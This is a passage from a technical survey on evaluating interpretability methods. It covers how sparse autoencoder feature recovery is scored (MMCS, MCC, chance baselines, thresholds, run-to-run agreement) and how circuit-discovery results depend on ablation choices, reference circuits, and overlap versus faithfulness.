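Adding directions to an SAE never lowers its MMCS. Conjecture saw this as useful, because an SAE with too many latents should leave some of them dead (never activating), and taking the maximum ignores them. In their tests, dictionaries up to eight times too large still had a high MMCS. But extra directions matter if they are active. Someone who trained the third SAE in the table on a real model would have 100 false features to explain and no way of telling them from the true ones. It makes sense to remove dead latents first and then report the learned-to-true score. Plascencia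 (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, counts a latent as live if its activation exceeds $10^{-8}$ on at least one evaluation sample.

MCC can be high even when a small dictionary misses most of the true features, because it divides by the size of the smaller set. One of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's narrow SAEs could have an MCC of 1 and still miss 12,288 of the 16,384 true features. MCC works for comparing SAEs of the same width, but it doesn't measure the share of true features recovered.

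MCC also ignores the sign of a direction. Song and colleagues count two directions as the same feature if one is any nonzero multiple of the other. This suits their synthetic data, where each coefficient is as likely to be negative as positive. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) argue that coefficients in language models should be nonnegative, because the opposite direction often means a different or even contradictory concept. Most SAEs have nonnegative latents, so a latent that points exactly opposite a feature can only subtract it, yet it would count as a perfect match under MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use absolute cosines even though their coefficients are never negative. This probably inflates the scores of few latents, but signed cosines would avoid the problem with no drawback.

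### The score of a random dictionary

In the setup of *Sanity Checks*, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a random dictionary would get an MMCS of 0.35, so that score is not evidence of partial recovery there.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution. The squared cosine between two random directions in $D$ dimensions follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{D-1}{2}$. If $F_D$ is its cumulative distribution function, the best absolute cosine among $L$ random directions satisfies

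$$P(\text{best}\le x)=\big[F_D(x^2)\big]^{L}.$$

For $D=100$ and $L=3{,}200$, the best match typically has a cosine of about 0.36, or 0.35 if the sign counts. The usual approximation, $\sqrt{2\ln L/D}$, gives 0.40, which is a little high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also offer $\sqrt{\ln L/D}$, which gives 0.28 and is too low.

The chance level depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the size of the dictionary. With ten times as many random directions, the chance level rises only from 0.35 to about 0.40. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 768 dimensions, the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.15. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore strong evidence of some relationship in their benchmark, but almost no evidence of one in *Sanity Checks*. One way to put scores on a common scale is to subtract the chance level $c$ and divide by $1-c$. An MMCS of 0.50 becomes 0.23 when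 $c$ is 0.35.

Chance MCC is especially high on very small synthetic problems. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on 16 features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents on each sample, had an MCC of 0.97, while standard SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty instead, had 0.63. But 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6, so 0.63 is little evidence of partial recovery.

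The simplest safeguard is to score a random dictionary of the same size. *PhysSAE* (2026) does this for SAEs trained on networks that solve differential equations. This check is only a minimum, because a learned direction can be far from random and still be wrong. An equal blend of $k$ orthogonal features has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each one, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.50 for four.

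### Choosing a threshold

To exclude blends and chance resemblances, many researchers report a recovery rate instead of a mean. It is the share of true features whose best match reaches some cosine $\tau$:

$$R(\tau)=\frac1N\,\big|\{\,i:\max_j\cos(d_i,w_j)\ge\tau\,\}\big|.$$

In the three-feature example, the recovery rate is 100% at a threshold of 0.8, 67% at 0.9 and 33% at 0.95. With one-to-one matching, it is only 67% at 0.8. If no best cosine is negative, MMCS is the area under $R(\tau)$ from 0 to 1, so it includes the low thresholds that random directions would pass.

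A learned unit vector with cosine $\tau$ to a feature has a fraction $1-\tau^2$ of its squared length orthogonal to that feature. That fraction is 51% at 0.7, 36% at 0.8, 19% at 0.9 and 10% at 0.95. An equal blend of two orthogonal features has a cosine of about 0.707 with each, so a threshold of 0.7 accepts it as a match for both, while a threshold of 0.9 rejects it.

Few researchers derive their threshold from such considerations. *Sanity Checks* uses 0.8, and Plascencia uses 0.95 because it was part of a published open problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025) have a better reason for using 0.7 in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. When they matched the latents of two SAEs, the cosines formed a high cluster and a low one, and 0.7 falls in the clear gap between them, so moving the threshold slightly would change little.

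Without such a gap, the recovery rate can depend heavily on the threshold, as Plascencia's results show. Plascencia trained standard SAEs with 256 latents on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. At the sparsity penalty that worked best, the median feature had a best cosine of 0.73, so over 50% of features count as recovered at a threshold of 0.7. On average, 9% do at 0.9 and 0.5% at 0.95. Doubling the number of latents and using a smaller penalty raised recovery to 13% at 0.9 and 3.6% at 0.95.

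These figures are all correct, but a paper that reported only one would give a very different impression depending on which one it reported. Plotting $R(\tau)$ for every threshold, with the chance level marked, avoids having to choose a threshold and takes no extra computation. The random baseline here is about 0.35, so a median of 0.73 means that training moved the directions much closer to the true features, though most are still too far away to identify a feature with confidence.

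### Whether the latent is active at the right times

Cosines with $W_{\text{dec}}$ evaluate the decoder, which determines the direction a latent adds to the reconstruction, but not the encoder, which determines when the latent is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a TopK SAE can learn exactly the right decoder direction and almost never use it, because other latents usually have higher activations. In its experiments, a latent's cosine to a true feature had a correlation of 0.66 with how specific the effect of ablating that latent was, so the cosine accounts for somewhat under half of the variation in specificity.

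With synthetic data, researchers also know when each true feature is present, so they can compare its activity directly with a latent's. They can correlate the latent's activation with the feature's true coefficient across samples, or treat the latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Precision is then the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that activate the latent.

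Counting correct entries would be misleading because most features are absent from most samples. Arpit and colleagues generated signals in which each of 200 features was present 2% of the time, so an encoder that always output zero would be right 98% of the time. They weighted the errors so that present features, as a group, counted as much as absent ones. This gives the all-zero encoder an error of 50% on binary signals. Their trained autoencoder had a weighted error of 0.15%.

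In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the best SAEs had an average $F_1$ of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contain enough information to detect those features more accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because each one had its own tuned threshold, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. The SAE average is over latents, so features that no latent matches do not lower it.

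Direction scores can rise while activity scores fall. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more between samples, MCC rose and $F_1$ fell for every type of SAE. They suggest that the variation makes a feature's direction easier to learn, but weak occurrences are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features.

Cosine similarity works poorly for some SAEs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs in which each learned direction has only a few nonzero entries. A direction with 32 nonzero entries out of 512 can have a cosine of at most 0.25 with a true direction that is spread evenly over all 512, even if both represent the same feature. Measuring how often the learned and true features are active together avoids this problem. But for ordinary SAEs on GPT-2, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that activation-based similarity and decoder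 cosine were highly correlated for similar features, and the cosine takes much less compute.

### Comparing two training runs

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can still compute any of these scores between two SAEs trained from different random starting points. Conjecture did this, reasoning that two dictionaries that agree are probably both right, because there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong and only one way to be right. In their synthetic tests, agreement peaked at the correct dictionary size and sparsity penalty, but on a small language model, MMCS between dictionaries never rose much above 0.4.

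In a larger test, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched the latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. A latent counts as shared if both matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both cosines are at least 0.7. The best of 32,768 random directions in this model's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given latent, so a match would almost never reach 0.7 by chance.

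The two Pythia SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The matching method made little difference, because the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbour. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared latents may still be correct despite a low figure like this. Many of them were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. If a model has more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs can each find a different set of true features. Two SAEs that each learned a random 4,096 of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 16,384 features would share only about a quarter of their latents, even if every latent were correct. But disagreement does count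 against the idea that one SAE gives a complete list of a model's features, as Paulo and Belrose conclude.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They report an MCC of 0.80 between runs for TopK SAEs on language model activations, and found that latents with more similar directions tended to have more similar explanations. An average of 0.80 is hard to compare with a 42% share. If 60% of latents had a cosine of 0.99 and the rest had 0.50, the average would be 0.79, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

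Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to treat agreement as evidence. Suppose that each sample contains at most $k$ features, and that no two combinations of up to $k$ features produce the same activation. Then, given enough suitable samples, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and reconstruct the data perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scaling of their directions. For 16 features with three active, the theorem guarantees this with 940,800 suitably chosen samples, far more than the 50,000 used in their own experiment.

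In that experiment, agreement between runs closely followed recovery of the true features during training, and the two scores ended at similar values. The similar final scores were to be expected for both types of SAE. The TopK SAEs recovered the true features almost perfectly, so they had to agree with one another. The standard SAEs ended near the chance level, and dictionaries that are close to random agree with one another about as well as they agree with the true features. It is harder to judge recovery from agreement when different runs make the same mistake.

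Training runs can agree with each other on features that don't match the true ones, at least in theory. Plascencia cites a proof about two features, one of which is active only when the other is. Under an idealised training objective, the best dictionary has one direction for the more general feature and one for the sum of the two. All runs that find this optimum agree perfectly. But if the features are orthogonal, the second direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the more specific feature, so the MCC with the truth is 0.85.

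Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same directions as one trained on all of it, if several conditions hold. One condition is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. The theorem does not require this dictionary to be the true one, and the dictionary with the summed direction could be the best one.

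Their experiments suggest that current SAEs may be far from this limit. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, they compared runs on less data with a reference run on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. They also warn against counting a feature as reproduced just because the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm assigns every latent a partner, so both matchings can pair the same two latents even if they aren't very similar.

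## Whether the correct circuit exists before an ablation is chosen

Precision, recall and AUROC assume there is a correct set of edges to recover. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that a network and a set of prompts do not determine this set, because it also depends on the choice of ablation and output measure. The same edge can be essential when ablation replaces its value with zero but useless when ablation replaces it with a value from another prompt.

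Their clearest example is one of the compiled programs, whose circuits had seemed the safest references available.

### An edge that carries only positions

The program, which Miller and colleagues call X-Proportion, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its compiled network has two layers with one attention head each, but the program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. That leaves four nodes: the input, the MLP that marks each "x", the head that averages the marks, and the output. The head gets the marks from the MLP. It uses the input only for each token's position, which it needs to work out which tokens came earlier.

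Suppose we zero-ablate the edge from the input to the head. For the sequence a, x, b, x, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Without positions, the head can't distinguish earlier tokens from later ones, and if it weighted all four tokens equally, it would output 1/2 everywhere, so the edge is necessary.

Suppose we replace the edge's contribution with its value on another sequence, x, b, a, a. The tokens are different, but their positions are the same. The head uses only positions from this edge, so the output doesn't change, and by this test the edge is unnecessary.

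Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit includes the edge, but the methods they scored against it used corrupted activations from other inputs. With those activations the edge made no difference, so a perfect method would have left it out and scored lower as a result.

List reversal probably has the same problem, but worse. To reverse a list, the network must compute where each item goes, which depends only on the item's position and the list's length. If the clean and corrupted lists are equally long, as they are in Miller and colleagues' example, resampling never disturbs this part of the computation.

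Conmy and colleagues also ran their methods with zeros, which gives the following edge AUROCs:

| Task | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zeros | Subnetwork probing, corrupted | Subnetwork probing, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
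| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |

Zero ablation raises both methods' scores on the compiled tasks and lowers them on all three language tasks. We would expect this if Miller and colleagues are right, because the language references came from researchers who had used mean or resample ablation. The result isn't conclusive, since zeros may also push a trained language model into states where any search works badly. Scores for the third method, head importance scoring, barely change on any task.

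Miller and colleagues then kept resample ablation and changed the reference, dropping the edges that are unnecessary under resampling. All three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to score edges directly. The original versions score nodes, so they can't leave out an unimportant edge between two important nodes.

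Conmy and colleagues write in an appendix that they randomised the positions in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise the search misses every component that depends only on position. It is unclear why the scores were still so low if all their runs did this. Even so, the fix supports Miller and colleagues' argument, because it makes the edge necessary again without changing the network.

Everyone agrees on what each edge of X-Proportion carries, so the network's mechanism is not in doubt. The disagreement is over whether working out positions is part of the task, which the prompts alone don't determine. A reference can therefore be correct only for a stated ablation.

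### Six choices behind one percentage

A trained network raises the same problem with less hope of settling it by inspection. Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, separate head inputs, neurons, learned features |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Another input's value, a mean, zero, or the result of adding noise to the embeddings |
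| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit doesn't name |
| Direction | Put corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

It is easy to overlook which prompt an ablation runs and which components it changes. One can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations. Both tests are meant to show that the circuit can do the task. But restoring is a weaker test of the circuit's edges, because a restored node passes its clean output to every later component that reads it, including through edges outside the circuit.

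Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the indirect object circuit comes from ablating nodes outside the circuit with means, separately for each token position. Miller and colleagues changed parts of this procedure and measured the percentage of the network's logit difference that the circuit recovered:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
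| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means over more prompts | Higher |
| Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Ablating edges at specific token positions best matches the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of both edges and positions. The median score for this version is well over 100%, so the circuit typically scores higher than the full network. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues would have trusted their circuit less, and might have chosen different edges, if they had seen such scores.

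Scores also vary a lot between prompts. They are systematically higher when the names are in BABA order than in ABBA order. The interquartile range reaches about 50 percentage points, and a few prompts score in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full network's preference between the names is close to zero on those prompts.

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits, including one in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When everything is ablated to the mean, the model is right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When everything is resampled, it is never right, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. Resampling therefore removes the right answer and supplies a wrong one, which the circuit must counteract. Miller and colleagues don't treat the circuit's low resampling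 score as a refutation, because the researchers who described it wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not every part involved.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, have since scored the indirect object circuit under three kinds of replacement value. Its normalised faithfulness was 0.956 with means, 0.644 with resampling, and 0.906 with optimal ablation, which uses constants learned to keep the output close to the full model's. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) considers whether learned constants might bring out behaviour the circuit doesn't explain, as fine-tuning might. It argues that a constant adds no computation, so the method should only reduce what the model can do.

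### What hand-made references get right

A reference made by hand depends on its makers' ablation, and on their judgement about what to include. Conmy and colleagues think their references probably contain extraneous edges and miss more important ones. They also ran each reference on its own, with corrupted activations everywhere else:

| Reference | Score of the reference alone | Score of the full model | KL divergence from the full model |
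|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (logit difference) | 3.24 | 4.11 | 0.44 |
| Greater-Than (probability difference) | 72% | 84% | 0.078 |
| Docstring (logit difference) | −1.6 | 0.48 | 1.1 |

The Docstring reference gets a negative score, so on average it ranks a wrong variable name above the right one. Its 37 edges are the connections the original analysts thought were most important. They had tested the heads but not the edges, because they had no software for ablating single edges. ACDC's highest AUROC on any language task, 0.982, measures its agreement with this untested list.

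The Greater-Than reference behaves much more like its model, but Conmy and colleagues' compromise omits many edges in the published circuit. A method that recovered the published circuit exactly would therefore be scored as having many false positives.

Gupta and colleagues checked the indirect object reference by resampling one node at a time and measuring the share of trials in which the output was no longer the right answer. This share was higher on average for nodes in the circuit (0.028) than for nodes outside it (0.009), but some nodes outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. The comparison leaves out the first MLP, which had an effect of 0.999 but isn't part of the published analysis.

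Zhang and colleagues show that the parts missing from the published circuit can matter for particular prompts. GPT-2 small sometimes predicts the wrong name, and the circuit reproduced only 14% of these errors in a test with mean ablation. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised this to 75%, while agreement on the prompts that the model gets right fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Whether these additions belong in the reference depends on whether the task is "name the indirect object" or "do what GPT-2 small does with these sentences". The published circuit fits the first task much better than the second.

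### Whether trained-in circuits settle the matter

Gupta and colleagues offer InterpBench, a set of models trained to contain specified circuits, to avoid unreliable reference circuits. This removes errors of human judgement, but the training penalises parts outside the circuit only for influence that appears under resampling.

Nodes outside the circuit had almost no effect when ablated one at a time with means, just as with resampling. With zeros, they still had no effect in eight of the 16 main models, but they did in the other eight. In the worst model, which compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens so far, half of the outside nodes changed the output in at least 75% of trials.

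Most of the outside nodes with large effects varied little from input to input, which fits the harmless explanation that they contribute only a constant. The X-Proportion edge is a similar case, except that here the reference leaves the constant out. Exceptions included one model's final MLP, whose role Gupta and colleagues say they don't understand well.

A harder test, used to measure faithfulness, is to ablate everything outside the circuit at once. With mean ablation, the 14 classification models' accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. The model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens was never within 0.05 of the right value, and was within 0.25 only 84% of the time. So a circuit that is correct by construction can look unfaithful even when ablating any single outside node has little effect.

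This may be because training swapped only one part outside the circuit at a time, so the network never learned to work with several swapped at once. For the 69 models that Gupta and colleagues added later, each training step swaps about half of the outside parts together. They made this change to stop unused parts from learning to act as backups.

InterpBench is therefore a suitable reference for methods that use resample ablation, as most methods tested on it do. But it could penalize a method that uses zero ablation for correctly reporting that a node outside the reference circuit matters.

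### Matching the ablation and stating the task

Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as it was originally specified. A circuit given as edges needs edge ablation, and one that specifies token positions needs ablation by position. They add that an overlap score can mislead if the reference came from a different ablation than the method uses. This advice is reasonable and easy to follow, but on small compiled programs, matching the ablation lets every method score perfectly, so the test can't tell them apart.

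They advise researchers to choose the replacement value by deciding what the task is. Researchers should use zeros if they want the indirect object circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and means if they take that decision for granted. The principle is sound, but zeros are a crude way to apply it because they remove every constant that later components rely on, including those unrelated to names. Resampling from corrupted prompts whose next word isn't a name would be more precise. It would remove the information that a name should come next and keep most of the rest, much as randomising positions did for the compiled programs.

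### Reporting the worst cases

Miller and colleagues also ask for worst-case results. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, worked out how to report them. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones for each of three tasks and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on all million pairs:

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
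|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

A maximum depends on how many pairs one happens to draw, so they also derive a bound for percentiles. To bound the $p$-th percentile from above, draw $n$ independent samples and take the one at rank $r=\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil$, counting from the smallest. The probability that this value is at least the true percentile is

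$$F_{\text{Binom}}(r-1;\,n,\,p),$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the binomial distribution. With $p=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.005$, 1,049 samples are enough for 95% confidence.

The indirect object circuit fails worst when the gift is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in those contexts. The Greater-Than circuit performs best, and its top answer matches the model's even in its ten worst cases.

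But worst cases depend on the ablation too. Seven of the ten worst Docstring pairs share one corrupted input, which has a parameter called "file", and the circuit then predicts "file" although the clean prompt doesn't contain it. The means in the table are far above the divergences of 0.44, 1.1 and 0.078 that Conmy and colleagues measured for their references. Much of the difference probably comes from how clean and corrupted prompts were paired. Conmy and colleagues' corrupted indirect object prompts changed only the names, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the place and the object change as well. Both groups used resample ablation, so the name of the ablation isn't enough to specify the test.

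### What later researchers do

The most common response has been to choose one ablation and use it throughout. Mueller and colleagues compare several ablations as ways of finding circuits, but they evaluate every circuit with values from counterfactual prompts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses mean ablation for all its evaluations. So does *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), because patching in activations from other prompts made good scores easier to get but led to less satisfying circuits. Using one ablation makes results comparable within a study but doesn't show whether they would hold under a different one.

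Fewer researchers repeat their experiments under other ablations, and the results depend on how much of the network they ablate. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that has learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a small group of heads made the model go back to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from another prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani measured the damage from zero-ablating circuits, and their conclusions held when they used mean ablation instead.

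Results are much less stable when everything outside a small circuit is ablated. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) fine-tunes models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then tests the resulting circuits by replacing the ablated edges with values from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation instead, the accuracy of two of its Docstring circuits, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, falls to zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reaches 0.92. The paper attributes this to sensitivity growing with the share of edges ablated, and InterpBench's models show the same pattern when all the nodes outside the circuit are ablated at once. A second ablation method is therefore most useful in faithfulness tests on small circuits, which ablate nearly the whole network.

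## Whether overlap with a reference predicts behaviour

Even with a trusted reference and a fixed ablation, precision and recall measure only how well the parts a method found match the reference. Researchers who use these scores often also assume that a circuit with most of the right parts will reproduce most of the network's behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, tested this assumption and found circuits that had nearly all the right parts but reproduced none of the network's behaviour.

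### Most of the right nodes, none of the behaviour

They studied GPT-2 small on six tasks, two of which, indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than, have circuits found by hand. In the other four, the model picks a pronoun for a stereotyped profession ("The nurse said that"), names the country a capital belongs to, makes a verb agree with its subject ("The keys on the cabinet"), or names a category ("diamonds, and other"). They scored every edge with edge attribution patching (EAP), with its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG), and by actually patching it. To build a circuit, they started at the output and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that fed a node already in the circuit. They then ran the model with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit and computed the circuit's normalised faithfulness.

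EAP is good at finding the nodes in circuits that were found by hand, but the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the IOI circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%. Because of these results, *PAHQ* (2025), which presents a faster, lower-precision way to run automated circuit discovery, reports faithfulness alongside ROC scores.

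The 90% is a recall over nodes, so it doesn't account for which connections the circuit keeps, and these can greatly affect accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a set of edges in Pythia-1.4b that recurs in circuits for copying a sequence of words. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components, rather than only the selected ones, raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. The IOI reference also leaves out the MLPs, so a circuit could contain nearly all of the reference's heads but lack an MLP that they depend on.

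The subject-verb agreement results show that measuring overlap by edges doesn't solve the problem. This task has no hand-found reference, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared the EAP and EAP-IG circuits with one they built from real patching scores. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped with this reference more than EAP-IG's did, in both nodes and edges. But EAP's circuit had poor faithfulness, while the other two had good faithfulness. This is probably because EAP missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP. Without that edge, the first MLP processes the corrupted sentence and passes the result to every component that reads from it.

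### How one missing edge can cost everything

Suppose a network with 100 edges computes its answer along a single path of four edges, from the input through three components to the output. One method returns only three of those four edges. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its $F_1$ is 0.86, but no information about the clean input reaches the output, so its faithfulness is 0. Another method returns the whole path and 46 irrelevant edges. Its precision is 0.08 and its $F_1$ is 0.15, but its faithfulness is 1.

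Overlap also gives equal weight to important and unimportant edges. Suppose four of the reference's 20 edges form a path that carries 90% of the effect, and the other 16 share the remaining 10%. A circuit missing only one edge of the path has 95% recall but at most 10% faithfulness, while a circuit missing all 16 minor edges has 20% recall but 90% faithfulness.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* suggests a measure that weights each edge by its importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits. This only partly helps, because a sum over edges doesn't account for the fact that a path works only when all of its edges are present. Suppose the reference circuit has a four-edge path and sixteen minor edges, and we weight each edge by the effect of patching it alone. Each edge on the path gets 0.9, and the minor edges get 0.1 between them. A circuit with only the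 path scores 3.6/3.7, or 97%, which is about right. But a circuit that lacks one edge of the path and has all the other edges scores 2.8/3.7, or 76%, even though it has lost at least nine tenths of the behaviour.

### Where overlap does carry information

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also compared circuits for different tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful. They added three tasks that probably share a mechanism with the first six: Greater-Than with prices, Greater-Than with number sequences, and naming the capital of a country. They computed the Jaccard overlap for every pair of circuits and ran each circuit on the other's task. Faithfulness on the other task correlated with both node overlap (0.86) and edge overlap (0.83).

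Those are strong correlations, but they come mostly from easy cases. Unrelated tasks typically had edge overlaps between 0.05 and 0.15 and cross-task faithfulness near zero. The Greater-Than tasks had edge overlaps of about 0.4, and their circuits worked well on one another's prompts. Moderate overlap was much less informative. The category and capital-to-country circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Jaccard overlap is the same in both directions, so a faithfulness prediction based on it alone must be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them.

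The category circuit can do more, probably because it is much larger. Recall depends on which circuit is used as the reference, and it reflected this effect of size, but it also overestimated the similarity between other pairs, such as Greater-Than and categories.

A correlation across a varied set of circuits may also disappear within a narrower set. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares 80 pairings of a structural metric with a functional one across five Pythia models. In 47 of them, a correlation that looked strong across all the models reversed or disappeared within individual models. A correlation of 0.86 across nine tasks therefore doesn't mean that overlap can rank several good circuits for the same task, which it must do to be useful in a benchmark.

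High overlap may also reflect the discovery method more than the task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks using EAP-IG and a second method. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up over 93% of the EAP-IG circuits, so those circuits had to be similar. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports that circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting the items in a sequence had higher node overlaps (0.36 to 0.42) than most pairs (0.20 to 0.30), yet they performed worse on other tasks than other circuits did.

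The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested whether five language models handle the form of language, such as grammar, separately from functional abilities such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for formal tasks did not overlap especially strongly with one another. But when Hanna and colleagues ran the circuits on each other's tasks, the formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the functional circuits did the opposite.

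*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports similar disagreements between circuits' overlap and their performance on each other's tasks. The researchers suggest that a few high-impact edges may support several tasks, so low overlap need not mean that the mechanisms are independent. But running circuits on each other's tasks is biased towards large circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for spelling out an expression like "2 * 1 + 3" in words could also do the calculation reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues think these circuits, which they had fixed at 2.5% of all edges, contained more than the spelling task needed.

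### A reference that fails the causal test

In all these cases, a circuit resembles its reference and fails to behave like the network. The Docstring task shows the reverse, because its reference prefers a wrong variable name when it runs alone. Conmy and colleagues compared it with other circuits for the task, including three from ACDC:

| Circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
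|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reference | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| The eight published heads, with all connections | 464 | −0.62 | 0.83 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| ACDC, run on logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

The 34-edge circuit is very similar to the reference and prefers a wrong name just as strongly as the reference does, while the 98-edge circuit prefers the right name. Even if the 98-edge circuit contains all 37 reference edges, its precision can't exceed 37/98, or 0.38, and the limit for the 258-edge circuit is 0.14. Precision would therefore favour the 34-edge circuit, although the other two behave much more like the model. The 98-edge circuit's logit difference is somewhat less impressive because the search optimised that metric, but its KL divergence, which the search did not optimise, is also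 lower than the reference's.

The IOI reference is much better, reaching 79% of the model's logit difference on its own. It would still narrowly miss the 85% threshold that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used to choose circuits to compare.

### Reading the two scores together

| Overlap | Faithfulness | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The method found the reference mechanism, and that mechanism is enough for the behaviour on these prompts. |
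| High | Low | The circuit lacks something essential. The reference may lack it too. |
| Low | High | The circuit is enough for the task, but it may contain many unnecessary edges or work differently from the reference. The reference may also be wrong. |
| Low | Low | The method probably failed, if the reference itself passes the same causal test. |

Running the reference alone under the same ablation helps to interpret three of these four results. If the reference is faithful but a circuit with 90% of its edges is not, the missing 10% probably matters, and restoring those edges one at a time can show which ones do. If neither is faithful, as on Docstring, the method may have accurately recovered a bad reference. If the circuit scores low on both overlap and faithfulness and the reference is also unfaithful, there is little basis for blaming the method.

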